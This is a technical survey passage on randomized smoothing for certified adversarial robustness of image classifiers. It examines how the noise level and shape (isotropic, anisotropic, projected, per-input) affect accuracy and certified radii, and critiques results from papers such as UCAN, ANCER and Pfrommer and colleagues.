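*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) gives the same calculation for any number of classes. With ten classes, the inner class can win with just over a tenth of the votes if the other nine split the rest evenly, and in that case the smoothed classifier still predicts it until σ is about 8a. However, the usual certificate requires more than half of the votes, so the class has no certified radius once σ exceeds 1.48a.

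The limit on the noise depends on how the classes are arranged, which can't be determined from the data's variance. Inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29 whatever their labels. The inner class disappears at σ = 0.37 if it occupies the middle half of that range, but at σ = 0.074 if it occupies only the middle tenth.

### Many dimensions

In d dimensions, isotropic noise has a typical length of σ√d, and the length varies little when d is large. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, it varies by only about 1%. If a class fills a ball of radius R, nearly all noisy copies of its central point stay inside the ball until σ√d exceeds R, after which nearly all fall outside. The class therefore disappears at a σ of about R/√d. Mohapatra and colleagues computed the exact values for R = 1, which are about 0.65 in 3 dimensions and 0.14 in 50. The general bound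 they prove for two classes is √2 times R/√d. On CIFAR-10, a class that filled a ball of radius 10 would disappear at σ = 0.18.

A region can also shrink without disappearing. Mohapatra and colleagues show that smoothing pushes back the tip of a cone-shaped region by a distance proportional to σ. For two classes and a cone whose sides make an angle θ with its axis, the distance is roughly σ√(d − 1)/tan θ, because the cone has to be wide enough to contain the noise. On CIFAR-10, with θ = 45 degrees and σ = 0.25, the tip moves back by about 14. For comparison, the longest distance between any two valid images, from all black to all white, is 55.

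Every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 lies in a ball of radius √d/2 around uniform mid-grey. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude from these results that a class whose region lies inside that ball cannot be certified for σ of 0.708 or more, in any number of dimensions. The more exact calculation above gives a limit of about 0.5 when d is large. Yet Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at a radius of 3.0 using σ = 1.0, so the class regions of their network must extend well outside the ball. Training on noisy images probably explains this, since most of those images have pixel values outside the range 0 to 1 and the network learns to classify them too. The limit applies to classifiers whose class regions stay close to the clean data.

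### Unequal damage between classes

Since σ is the same for every class but the classes' regions differ in size, the noise should damage some classes more than others. Mohapatra and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, using the same σ in training and in smoothing.

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean certified radius, all images | Mean certified radius, correctly classified images |
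|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The last column keeps rising because it leaves out the images that the classifier gets wrong. If those images count as zero, the average radius peaks at a σ of 0.5 to 1.0, but accuracy on the worst class has already fallen to 42% at σ = 0.5 and 21% at σ = 1.0. One classifier at σ = 1.0 got 22% of cats right and 68% of ships.

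The imbalance is far worse when the network is trained without noise. Smoothing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5 cut accuracy to zero on at least three-quarters of the classes, while one class reached 98%, presumably because the network assigned most noisy images to it. On ImageNet, smoothing an ordinary network with σ = 0.25 lowered the median class's accuracy from 78% to 10%.

Training with noise helps because it enlarges compact classes, but it can also enlarge the wrong ones. In a simplified version of an example that Mohapatra and colleagues analyse, half of the inputs belong to class A and are all at 0. The other half belong to class B, with nine-tenths of them at −0.1 and one-tenth at 0.9. Class A is therefore slightly more common than B near zero, with 50% of all inputs against 45%. Under noise with σ = 0.25, the noisy copies of these two nearby groups overlap so much that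 the best guess at −0.1 is A. After smoothing, the classifier gets only the distant tenth of class B right, although the two classes are equally common and never overlap in the clean data.

Training on more noisy copies of each image did not solve the problem. With σ = 0.25, Mohapatra and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst class rose from 55% with one copy to 68% with ten, but fell to 48% with fifty. They call for noise augmentation that depends on the geometry of the data. Their results make a good case for looking beyond one isotropic σ, but the researchers did not test an alternative.

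### When training with noise becomes necessary

In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) report that when noise exceeds a threshold, a network must be trained with noise to reach reasonable accuracy. They put the threshold at about the standard deviation of the values that receive the noise, which can be pixels, hidden-layer values or weights. Weights are small, so their threshold is very low. In one network, noise of 0.01 on the weights barely reduced accuracy but gave no robustness, and noise of 0.02 reduced accuracy to chance. After training with noise, the network still worked with noise of 0.07 and became more robust, but it lost some accuracy on clean images.

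For pixels, accuracy falls at noise levels well below one standard deviation of the data. In the same study, uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, whose standard deviation of 0.058 is less than a third of the pixels' own, lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 70.7%. Mohapatra and colleagues found that at least one class had zero accuracy at σ = 0.12, about 0.6 standard deviations. The threshold of one standard deviation is better read as the point by which an ordinary network has already failed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists the need to train with noise as one of two key limitations of standard randomized smoothing, whose certified accuracy drops sharply without such training.

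Dziedzic and Krishnan also concluded that the size of a perturbation matters more than its distribution. They compared Gaussian and uniform noise with several kinds of image compression, one of which chooses its directions from the image. At similar ℓ2 distortion, all of them restored accuracy on attacked images to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. However, the attacker in this experiment did not know there was a defence. When the attacker designed images to withstand Laplace noise, accuracy under the Gaussian defence on CIFAR-10 was only 23.8%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the shape of the noise matters against an informed attacker.

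Gao and colleagues studied the loss of accuracy by modelling a noise-trained classifier as a vote among the training points, in which nearer points count for more. They prove that above some critical σ, this model can no longer reproduce every possible labelling of those points. For example, with Gaussian noise, a point surrounded by ten points of another class, all at distance r, is misclassified once σ exceeds 0.47r. The critical σ is based on the worst possible labelling, but close neighbours in real data usually share a label, so it does not predict the σ at which a real classifier starts to fail.

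Their experiments support the general idea. On MNIST images with random labels, a network trained without noise memorised every label, and training accuracy fell steadily as they added noise. With true labels, accuracy under attack on all four datasets rose and then fell as σ increased.

### Which data benefit from noise in training

Training with noise does not always help a smoothed classifier. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) argue that whether it helps depends on the interference distance, their term for the gaps between separate regions of the same class. They study accuracy only on unaltered inputs and allow the training noise to differ in size from the smoothing noise.

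Here is their one-dimensional example with numbers added. Class 1 occupies the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1.2 to 2.2, class 0 occupies everything else, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2.2. The defender smooths with uniform noise of up to 2.1 in either direction. Class 1 covers a length of at most 2 in a window of 4.2, so it gets at most 48% of the votes and the smoothed classifier never predicts it. The error rate is 91%, because that is the share of inputs in class 1.

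Now the defender first trains with uniform noise of up to 0.25 in either direction. Around every point in the gap, most of the window belongs to class 1, so the model learns to assign the gap to class 1. Class 1 now has a length of 2.2 and wins the vote everywhere between 0 and 2.2. The vote is wrong only in the gap, and the error rate falls to 9%. If the gap were wider than 0.25, this training noise would not fill it and would not help.

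When the regions are so far apart that the noise cannot reach from one to another, training with noise fills no gaps between them and only shrinks the regions further. Pal and Sulam prove this for spherical regions and uniform noise. They also simulated discs of radius 10 scattered over a square. Training with noise improved accuracy only when the gaps between discs were smaller than 3 and the smoothing noise was large enough.

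The theory assumes that the trained model learns the average of the true labels around each point, weighted only by the noise. This is exactly true where all inputs within range of the noise are equally common, but images are not spread evenly, and uneven density causes the failure in the example with classes A and B.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some noise in training always improved the smoothed classifier. Pal and Sulam take this as a sign that the gaps between image classes are small. A simpler explanation is that a network trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones badly, whereas the theory assumes a model that gives the correct label everywhere. Pal and Sulam also acknowledge that nobody yet has an efficient way to measure the interference distance of a real dataset.

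### Selecting σ in practice

Most of this analysis dates from 2020 to 2023, and it has not produced a formula for finding the best σ for a given dataset. Researchers still use trial and error. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies models that predict numbers rather than classes, tries five values from 0.06 to 0.75 and compares the mean certified radii. The best value was 0.06 for a certificate that does not use the gradient of the smoothed model and 0.75 for one that does. The best σ for the same task can therefore differ by a factor of more than ten depending on the certificate, so no statistic of the data could determine it alone. Sun and colleagues instead let σ vary from one input to the next.

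Searching over a single σ may still be too narrow. In Pal and Sulam's experiments on images, the training noise that gave the highest accuracy was not always the same size as the smoothing noise, although Cohen and colleagues and many others use one value for both. An isotropic baseline therefore has two sizes to tune. If a method that learns its noise during training is compared with isotropic noise that has a single shared σ, it could score higher only because the baseline had one fewer size to tune.

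## Noise with different sizes in different directions, and what it can certify

Isotropic noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, including directions in which the classifier depends on fine detail. A defender can instead choose one covariance matrix S for all inputs, so that the noise is small in some directions and large in others. The certificate then covers an ellipsoid instead of a ball, and whether that is an improvement depends on how one measures the ellipsoid.

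### From a ball to an ellipsoid

The new certificate follows from the isotropic one by a change of units. Noise with covariance S has the form S^(1/2)z, where z is isotropic noise with σ = 1. Suppose the defender rescales every input to S^(−1/2)x, adds z, and undoes the rescaling just before the base classifier sees the result. The base classifier receives exactly the same noisy copies as before, but in the new units the noise is isotropic. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues therefore applies, and the vote cannot change for any shift shorter than Φ⁻¹(p). A change δ in the original units has length ‖S^(−1/2)δ‖ in the new ones, so the certificate covers every δ with

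$$\sqrt{\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta} < \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This region is an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the eigenvectors of S. The half-length of each axis is √λᵢ Φ⁻¹(p), where the eigenvalue λᵢ is the noise variance in that direction. An attacker with an ordinary ℓ2 budget can move along the shortest axis, so the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is √λ_min Φ⁻¹(p), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) points out that, for a given p, larger variance in the other directions does not affect this radius. Hong and colleagues prove the change of units for any invertible matrix and for other noise distributions and norms. They also show that adding a constant offset to the noise does not change the region's shape or the formula for its size. An offset can still be useful because it changes which noisy copies the base classifier receives,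 which may raise p.

### Volume at equal total variance

The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_d}\;\,\Phi^{-1}(p)^d$$

If the total variance λ₁ + … + λ_d is fixed, the product of the eigenvalues is largest when they are all equal, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. At the same p, isotropic noise therefore certifies the largest volume as well as the largest ball. Shaped noise can certify a larger volume only if the base classifier has a higher p under it. To match the volume isotropic noise certifies, Φ⁻¹(p) must grow by a factor of √(A/G), where A is the arithmetic mean of the variances and G is their geometric mean.

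Noise with variances of 0.25 and 0.01 in two dimensions has A = 0.13 and G = 0.05. Compared with isotropic noise of variance 0.13 in both dimensions, it needs Φ⁻¹(p) to be 1.61 times as large.

| Noise variances | p | Half-lengths of the axes | Certified area | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.46 and 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.64 and 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
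| 0.25 and 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 and 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

The shaped noise has to raise p from 0.90 to about 0.98 to match the isotropic area, and even then its ℓ2 radius is less than half as large. Matching the radius would take a p of 0.999998, which 100,000 noisy copies are too few to establish. The break-even value of 0.98 is the same for an image with thousands of pixels as in two dimensions, if half the directions have one variance and half the other.

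Whether p rises depends on the direction of the noise relative to the decision boundary. In the two-feature example used earlier, the undefended classifier has weights (1, 20), so it responds mainly to the narrow feature. Matched noise with a total variance of 0.5 falls almost entirely on the broad feature and rarely changes the answer. For an input at the mean of its class, p is 0.999 with matched noise and 0.69 with isotropic noise. The matched noise certifies an ellipse with half-lengths of 2.24 and 0.22, and the isotropic noise certifies a circle of radius 0.25. The ellipse has eight times the area of the circle, although its ℓ2 radius is slightly smaller.

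That comparison holds the classifier fixed, but in practice defenders train with the same noise they use for smoothing. Training with matched noise does not change a linear classifier's decisions, so the ellipse does not change either. Training with isotropic noise moves the boundary away from the class means, and the circle's radius grows to 0.86. The circle's area is then 2.32, compared with 1.57 for the ellipse, so isotropic noise does better on both measures. As before, it also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

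### UCAN

Hong and colleagues published UCAN, the most extensive test of shaped noise on images, in October 2025. A full covariance matrix for one ImageNet input would have about 23 billion entries, so UCAN gives each pixel value its own noise level and ignores correlations. It starts from isotropic noise and multiplies it by a separate factor for each pixel value. The factors come from one of three generators:

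- A fixed pattern makes the noise weakest at the centre of the image and stronger towards the edges, on the assumption that the centre matters most.
- A dataset-wide generator learns one set of factors and offsets for all images. It is a small neural network with a constant input, and it trains together with the classifier.
- A per-input generator consists of two small networks. The first computes an offset for each pixel of the image, and the second computes the noise factors from the shifted image.

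The training loss for the two learned generators rewards both correct answers on noisy images and large noise factors. The reward for large factors depends on the average factor when the goal is to enlarge the certified volume, and on the smallest factor when the goal is to enlarge the ball.

Alongside the ℓ2 radius, Hong and colleagues report the alternative Lebesgue measure (ALM), the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's half-lengths, which equals the radius of a ball with the same volume. *ANCER* (2021), which fits an ellipsoid to each input separately, also compares regions by volume. The ALM is never smaller than the ℓ2 radius and can be far larger. A region with an ALM of 1 might extend 10 in half of its directions and only 0.1 in the rest, so an ℓ2 attacker could leave it by moving just 0.1.

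The per-input generator gave the best results. The table lists the certified accuracy that Hong and colleagues report for their method and earlier ones, by ordinary ℓ2 radius.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Isotropic noise, Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | UCAN, per-input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 32% | 57% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 14% | 36% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.25 | 4% | 23% | 65% |
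| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 62% | 58% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 44% | 50% |
| ImageNet, 3.5 | 9% | 19% | 38% |

On MNIST, UCAN certified 97% of images at a radius of 2.25, compared with 40% for the best earlier method. Measured by ALM, UCAN's certified accuracy was 57% on CIFAR-10 at 2.25 and 42% on ImageNet at 3.5. A region's ALM is at least as large as its radius, so the CIFAR-10 figure should be no lower than the 65% certified by radius. The two figures must come from separately trained generators. If so, the generator trained for radius also certified more images at an ALM of 2.25 than the one trained for ALM.

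How strong the isotropic baselines are varies between the experiments. In the direct comparison of the three generators with isotropic noise, the isotropic σ was 1 throughout. That is a poor choice for small radii, as Cohen and colleagues' own results show. Meanwhile, Hong and colleagues chose the upper limit on the dataset-wide factors separately for each dataset to get the best trade-off. They scaled the fixed pattern so that its average factor was about 1, which gives it more total variance than the isotropic noise. (Factors of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, but their squares average 1.25.)

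The tables of best results are fairer on ImageNet, where the isotropic figures match those Cohen and colleagues got with the best σ for each radius. But the isotropic figures for MNIST are identical to those for CIFAR-10 at all ten radii. This is almost certainly a copying error, since MNIST's handwritten digits are much easier to classify than CIFAR-10's small photographs.

### When only the ball counts

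UCAN's gains in ℓ2 radius come mostly from the per-input generator. Dataset-wide noise improved certified accuracy only modestly when measured by radius, but greatly when measured by ALM, which reached 6 on MNIST. The fixed pattern slightly improved certified accuracy by radius on some data and reduced it on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues explain that a generator can protect the important pixels by giving them little noise, but this lowers the smallest factor and therefore the radius.

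More generally, noise with covariance S is the sum of two independent parts: isotropic noise with variance λ_min and extra noise with covariance S − λ_min I. The certificate also holds for random base classifiers, so we can treat the extra noise as part of the base classifier. Shaped noise then certifies exactly the same ℓ2 ball as isotropic noise with σ = √λ_min does for this noisier base classifier. Extra noise only removes information, so it cannot improve the average accuracy of the best possible classifier of noisy images. It may still help an imperfect network, for example by masking a part of the image that misleads it. A defender who cares only about ℓ2 attacks should therefore compare shaped noise with isotropic noise at σ = √λ_min, as well as with isotropic noise of the same total variance.

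The per-input results seem to contradict this, but the shape of the noise may have little to do with their success. In the stated settings, the generator scales isotropic noise with σ = 1 by factors no greater than 1. With 100,000 noisy copies, the ℓ2 radius cannot exceed about 3.8 times the smallest factor. If the same settings apply to the ImageNet table, an image can be certified at 3.5 only if every factor lies between 0.92 and 1, which makes the noise nearly isotropic, and the classifier assigns at least 99.98% of the noisy copies to the correct class. Yet when Cohen and colleagues smoothed with σ = 1.0, their classifier got only 44% of ImageNet images right, even without an attack.

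The gain more likely comes from the offsets. Hong and colleagues observe that the per-input generator produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise, and an offset computed from the image could make the image's class much easier to recognise. The isotropic baseline has no offset, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the offset from the effect of the noise's shape. The per-input certificates may also be unsound, because an attacker who changes the image may also change the noise.

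### Removing the directions in which the data barely vary

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, take a different approach to the directions of low variance. Matched noise leaves these directions almost undisturbed, whereas their method stops the classifier from seeing them at all. It works as follows:

1. Take a random subset of the training images and find its first k principal components, which account for most of the variance.
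2. Reduce each new image to its k coordinates along these components.
3. Add isotropic Gaussian noise to the coordinates, turn them back into an image and classify it. Repeat many times and take a vote.

Pfrommer and colleagues keep 450 of the 3,072 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's images. They fine-tune the base classifier on the reconstructed images, which are slightly blurred.

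Let U be the matrix whose columns are the k components. If the vote is certified with radius R in the reduced space, the answer for the original image cannot change under any change δ to it with ‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R. Only the part of δ that lies along the components counts. With two components in three dimensions, the certified region is a circular cylinder that extends infinitely in the third direction. The certified region always contains the ordinary ℓ2 ball of radius R.

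The pillar is a limiting case of the ellipsoid. Adding noise in a discarded direction would not change any votes, because that direction never reaches the classifier. The variance there could therefore grow without limit at the same p, stretching the ellipsoid into a pillar. With matched noise, by contrast, the ellipsoid is shortest in the low-variance directions.

### Comparing volumes on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

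The pillar has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the cube of valid images, whose sides have length 1. They cannot compute this volume exactly, but they prove that it is at least

$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{\Gamma(k/2+1)}\,R^k\,(1-2R-2t)^{d-k}$$

The first two factors give the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius R. The last is a lower limit on how much room the cube leaves in the discarded directions. To calculate t, one finds the point closest to uniform mid-grey among all those with the same k coordinates as x. Its largest difference from grey in any pixel is t. The bound holds for R up to ½ − t. Finding t took about 16 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and was infeasible for ImageNet on the researchers' hardware.

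The volumes are all extremely small. Pfrommer and colleagues report that their regions are larger than those of *ANCER* by 706 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and by 2,453 on SVHN. These gaps are mostly due to the high dimension, since doubling the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 10⁹²⁵. Converting each median volume into the radius of a ball with the same volume makes the results easier to read.

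| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | Equivalent radius | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume | Equivalent radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 1.24 | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ | 4.1 |
| Isotropic smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 0.50 | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ | 0.54 |
| *ANCER* | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 0.73 | 91.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ | 0.65 |

By this measure, projection increases the equivalent radius by a factor of about 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on SVHN, whose images are easier to compress. The *ANCER* figures are favorable to that method because they leave out the mechanism that keeps its per-input certificates valid.

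However, the volume bound depends little on the certified radius R. It rises with R at first and then falls, because a wider pillar leaves less room for the other factor. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore replace R with a smaller value when that gives a larger bound, and on CIFAR-10 the best value is never above 0.07. Two classifiers with certified radii of 0.1 and 1.0 get the same bound for an image if t is the same, although the true volume grows with R and the second classifier is much harder to attack. The ℓ2 radii in the reduced space were very similar to those of ordinary isotropic smoothing. If only the certified ball matters, projection gives almost no benefit and lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points.

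Pfrommer and colleagues also tried projecting CIFAR-10 images onto random directions, using 1,500 of them to preserve enough of each image. The principal components generally gave larger certified volumes, so choosing the directions from the data helped beyond just reducing the dimension.

### Weighting the votes by the density of the data

The data can also determine which noisy copies count, rather than how large the noise is in each direction. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, begin with a simple example where ordinary smoothing fails. Inputs lie in two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and each disc is one class. The base classifier makes no mistakes on real inputs, but it assigns only the left disc to the left class and the rest of the plane, including all the empty space, to the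 right class.

Głuch and Urbanke note that when σ is about 1.48 or more, the smoothed classifier assigns every point to the right-hand class and so gets half of the inputs wrong. Less noise is enough, because a noisy copy of the left disc's centre stays inside the disc with probability 1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)), which falls below one half once σ exceeds 0.85.

The votes that cause this failure come from places where inputs never occur. Głuch and Urbanke therefore consider weighting each vote by the density of the data at the point where it lands. The answer for x becomes the class c with the largest value of

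$$\int \mathbf{1}\{f(z)=c\}\;\gamma(x-z)\;p_X(z)\,dz$$

where f is the base classifier, γ is the density of the noise and p_X is the density of the data. In the example, only points inside the two discs now have a vote. By symmetry, every x to the left of the vertical axis gets the left class and every x to the right gets the right class, whatever σ is. All inputs are then correct, and none lies closer than 1 to the boundary. No classifier could guarantee more for every input, because the discs are only 2 apart at their closest points.

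This success does not extend to all data. Głuch and Urbanke construct a distribution in which one class consists of a small central ball and a huge number of small balls on a sphere around it. The central ball is much denser than any other but contains only a tiny share of the data. If the base classifier errs only on the central ball, its wrong votes there outweigh the correct ones at every outer ball. In 1,000 dimensions, this raises the error rate from below 0.005% to at least 25%. The usual certificate is also unavailable, because the weights depend on where x lies. The same difficulty arises when a defender discards implausible copies.

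Their own solution replaces noise around x with a random division of the space into small cells. Each cell gets the class that the base classifier most often assigns to real inputs from that cell. If the cells are smaller than the gap between the classes, the new classifier's error rate is at most twice that of the base classifier. An attack succeeds only if it moves an input across a cell boundary, and because the boundaries are random, most inputs are some distance from one. The size of attack that the theory covers is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, but for data on a smooth low-dimensional surface, only the surface's dimension matters. In one thought experiment, the data lie on two intersecting circles, and the guarantee is the same regardless of how many dimensions the surrounding space has.

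The method needs unlabelled inputs for every cell that matters, which could be impractically many for images. Głuch and Urbanke suggest sampling each cell uniformly instead, which requires no data. They see the success of ordinary randomized smoothing as a sign that this might work, because smoothing also samples points without regard to the data's density. Training with noise probably contributes to that success.

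### Along the main directions or off them

Matched noise and projected smoothing both place their noise along the data's main directions. Projection stops the classifier from using the remaining directions, so its certificate covers changes of any size there, while matched noise may leave the classifier using them, and its certificate covers only small changes there. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the noise that UCAN learns for a whole dataset is weaker in the area that matters for classification. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a blank frame, so for that dataset the strongest noise falls largely on pixels that hardly ever vary, which is nearly the opposite of matched noise.

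The case for matched noise depends on the attacker having to respect the data's own variation, for instance because implausible inputs would attract attention. A Mahalanobis budget expresses this restriction. Projection is meant for an attacker who exploits directions that mean nothing to a person. Pfrommer and colleagues cite several studies in which the most useful directions for an attacker were perpendicular to the surface on which the data lie. An attacker with a plain ℓ2 budget has neither restriction and can combine both kinds of change.

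To test their assumption, Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network while allowing changes only in low-variance directions, which together account for 1% of the variance. The attack succeeded far more often than random noise of the same size, so the network is vulnerable in these directions. But it needed roughly four times the ℓ∞ budget to succeed as often as an unrestricted attack. Part of that gap may be due to a weaker search, since the restricted attack took 5 steps and the unrestricted one took 40. The network had also been trained with isotropic noise, which in the linear analysis makes a classifier rely less on low-variance directions.

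A second experiment measured how much each kind of change contributes. The attacker could alter every pixel by up to ε, but the ℓ2 length of the change along the main directions was also limited.

| Allowed change along the main directions | Isotropic smoothing, ε = 8/255 | Isotropic smoothing, ε = 32/255 | Projected smoothing, either ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 59% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 39% | 58% |
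| 1.0 | 34% | 20% | 35% |

Projection removes all the damage from changes along the discarded directions, which matters most when ε is large. It does little against changes along the main directions, which cut accuracy with projection from 79% to 35%. The certified radius for those changes is the same as in ordinary smoothing.

Projection also assumes that the discarded directions carry little information about the label. This is nearly true on CIFAR-10, where projection loses little accuracy, but false in the two-feature example. The first principal component in that example accounts for 98.5% of the variance, within the 95% to 99% that Pfrommer and colleagues recommend keeping. A classifier that sees only this component is right on 85% of unaltered inputs, compared with 98.7% for one that sees both features. Against the ℓ2 attack of size 0.3, its accuracy is 76%, slightly less than that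 of the classifier trained with isotropic noise. The direction that projection discards is the most informative one in the data and also the easiest to attack. The defender can tell from the covariance matrix that this direction has low variance, but not how much accuracy would be lost by discarding it.

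## Noise chosen separately for each input

A σ that suits inputs near the edge of their class's region can be a poor choice for inputs deep inside it, and vice versa. In the earlier example, a class occupies the interval from −a to a along a single feature. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius at the centre is about 0.9 if a is 1. If a is 3, the radius is still only 0.95, because it cannot exceed 3.8σ. With σ = 1.0, the radius is about 0.5 for the narrower class and 2.7 for the wider one.

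### Optimising σ for one input

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, leave the trained network unchanged and search for the σ that gives each input the largest certified radius. They use a more general formula for the radius, which also takes account of the second most likely class:

$$R = \sigma\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}$$

Here p_A is the probability of the top class and p_B is that of the runner-up. If the runner-up takes all the remaining probability, this is the same as σΦ⁻¹(p). Raising σ increases the first factor but usually shrinks the gap between the two classes. The search works as follows:

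1. Start from the σ used to train the network.
2. Draw noise z with variance 1 and run the network on x + σz.
3. Estimate how R responds to a small change in σ, and move σ slightly in the direction that increases R.
4. Repeat up to several hundred times, then certify the input with the final σ in the usual way.

The search lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another. Most of the experiments used only one noisy copy per step. A simple grid search with the same number of network evaluations did worse than leaving σ fixed, probably because the highest of many noisy estimates is often high by chance.

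The table gives the certified accuracy that Alfarra and colleagues reported for networks trained on noisy images.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Fixed σ | Per-input σ in certification only | Per-input σ in training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 40.1% | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 20.2% | 27.6% | 29.1% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49.0% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37.4% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
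| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12.0% | 14.6% | 17.2% |

The fixed-noise baseline is reasonable because it uses the best of three values of σ for each radius, although the per-input method also had its number of search steps tuned. Choosing noise per input also helped two stronger training methods. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, it raised certified accuracy from 46.7% to 52.1% for one and from 43.6% to 52.3% for the other.

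### Optimising the shape

*ANCER* extends the search to a separate noise level for every pixel value. Let θᵢ be the standard deviation of the noise on value i, and let r be half the gap Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). The certified region is then an ellipsoid with half-lengths θᵢr, and the method looks for the noise levels that solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; r\,(\theta_1\theta_2\cdots\theta_d)^{1/d} \quad\text{subject to}\quad r\min_i\theta_i \ge r^*_{\text{iso}}$$

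The objective is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid. On the right, r\*_iso is the best radius that isotropic noise gives for the same input. The constraint makes the ellipsoid contain the ball of radius r\*_iso, so increasing the volume cannot shrink the ellipsoid below that radius in any direction.

This problem is hard to solve, so *ANCER* solves a relaxed version. It adds a reward for the shortest half-length to the objective and keeps every θᵢ at or above the best isotropic σ. The solution can still violate the original constraint, because r may fall as the noise grows.

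On CIFAR-10, a network trained on noisy images had a certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 of 51% with fixed noise, 62% with the best isotropic σ for each input and 77% with the best shape. On ImageNet the figures were 56%, 59% and 70%. Shaped noise helped less consistently on a CIFAR-10 network trained to maximise its certified radius, and did worse than fixed noise at several of the larger radii.

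Shaped noise's strong results on ℓ2 radius are surprising, because it certifies the same ball as isotropic noise at the smallest θᵢ but with a noisier base classifier. Better optimisation may explain much of the gain. The search for a shape started from the isotropic solution and took 100 more steps with 100 noisy copies each, whereas the isotropic search typically used one copy per step.

### Generating the noise with a network

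*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* replaces the search with a small neural network that takes an image and returns a mean and a standard deviation for the noise on each pixel value. The network trains together with the classifier, using a loss with three terms. The first rewards correct answers on noisy images. The second keeps the smallest standard deviation, which limits the certified radius, close to a target. The third keeps the means small.

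The reported certified accuracy was much higher than with fixed isotropic noise. It rose from 14% to 45% at a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, and from 15% to 34% at a radius of 2.5 on ImageNet. The generator increased the running time per ImageNet image only slightly, from 27.1 to 27.4 seconds.

The paper attributes part of the improvement to the means, which can move an image towards the centre of its class before the classifier sees it. But the generator computes the means from the image, which the attacker can alter. An extreme generator could run an ordinary, undefended network on the image and then shift the image to a standard example of whatever class that network chose. Nearly all the noisy copies would get the same class, so every image would appear to have a radius close to the maximum of 3.8σ. Yet an attacker who fooled the undefended network with a tiny change would also change the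 final answer.

One experiment in the paper attacked the images before certifying them, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255. The share of ImageNet images classified correctly fell from 57% to 40% with the generator and from 44% to 30% with isotropic noise. This attack can change an ImageNet image by an ℓ2 distance of 24, far beyond any of the certified radii, so the experiment does not test the certificates.

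### Why the usual certificate fails

Cohen and colleagues' certificate compares votes at an input x and at a nearby point x′ under the same noise. If the defender chooses the noise level σ separately for each input, the votes at x′ may use a different σ, and the certificate at x does not cover them.

In high dimensions, even a small difference matters. Around the typical length of σ√d, the length of the noise has a standard deviation of only about σ/√2. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, this gives:

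| σ | Typical length | Standard deviation of the length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 27.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.52 | 28.82 | 0.37 |

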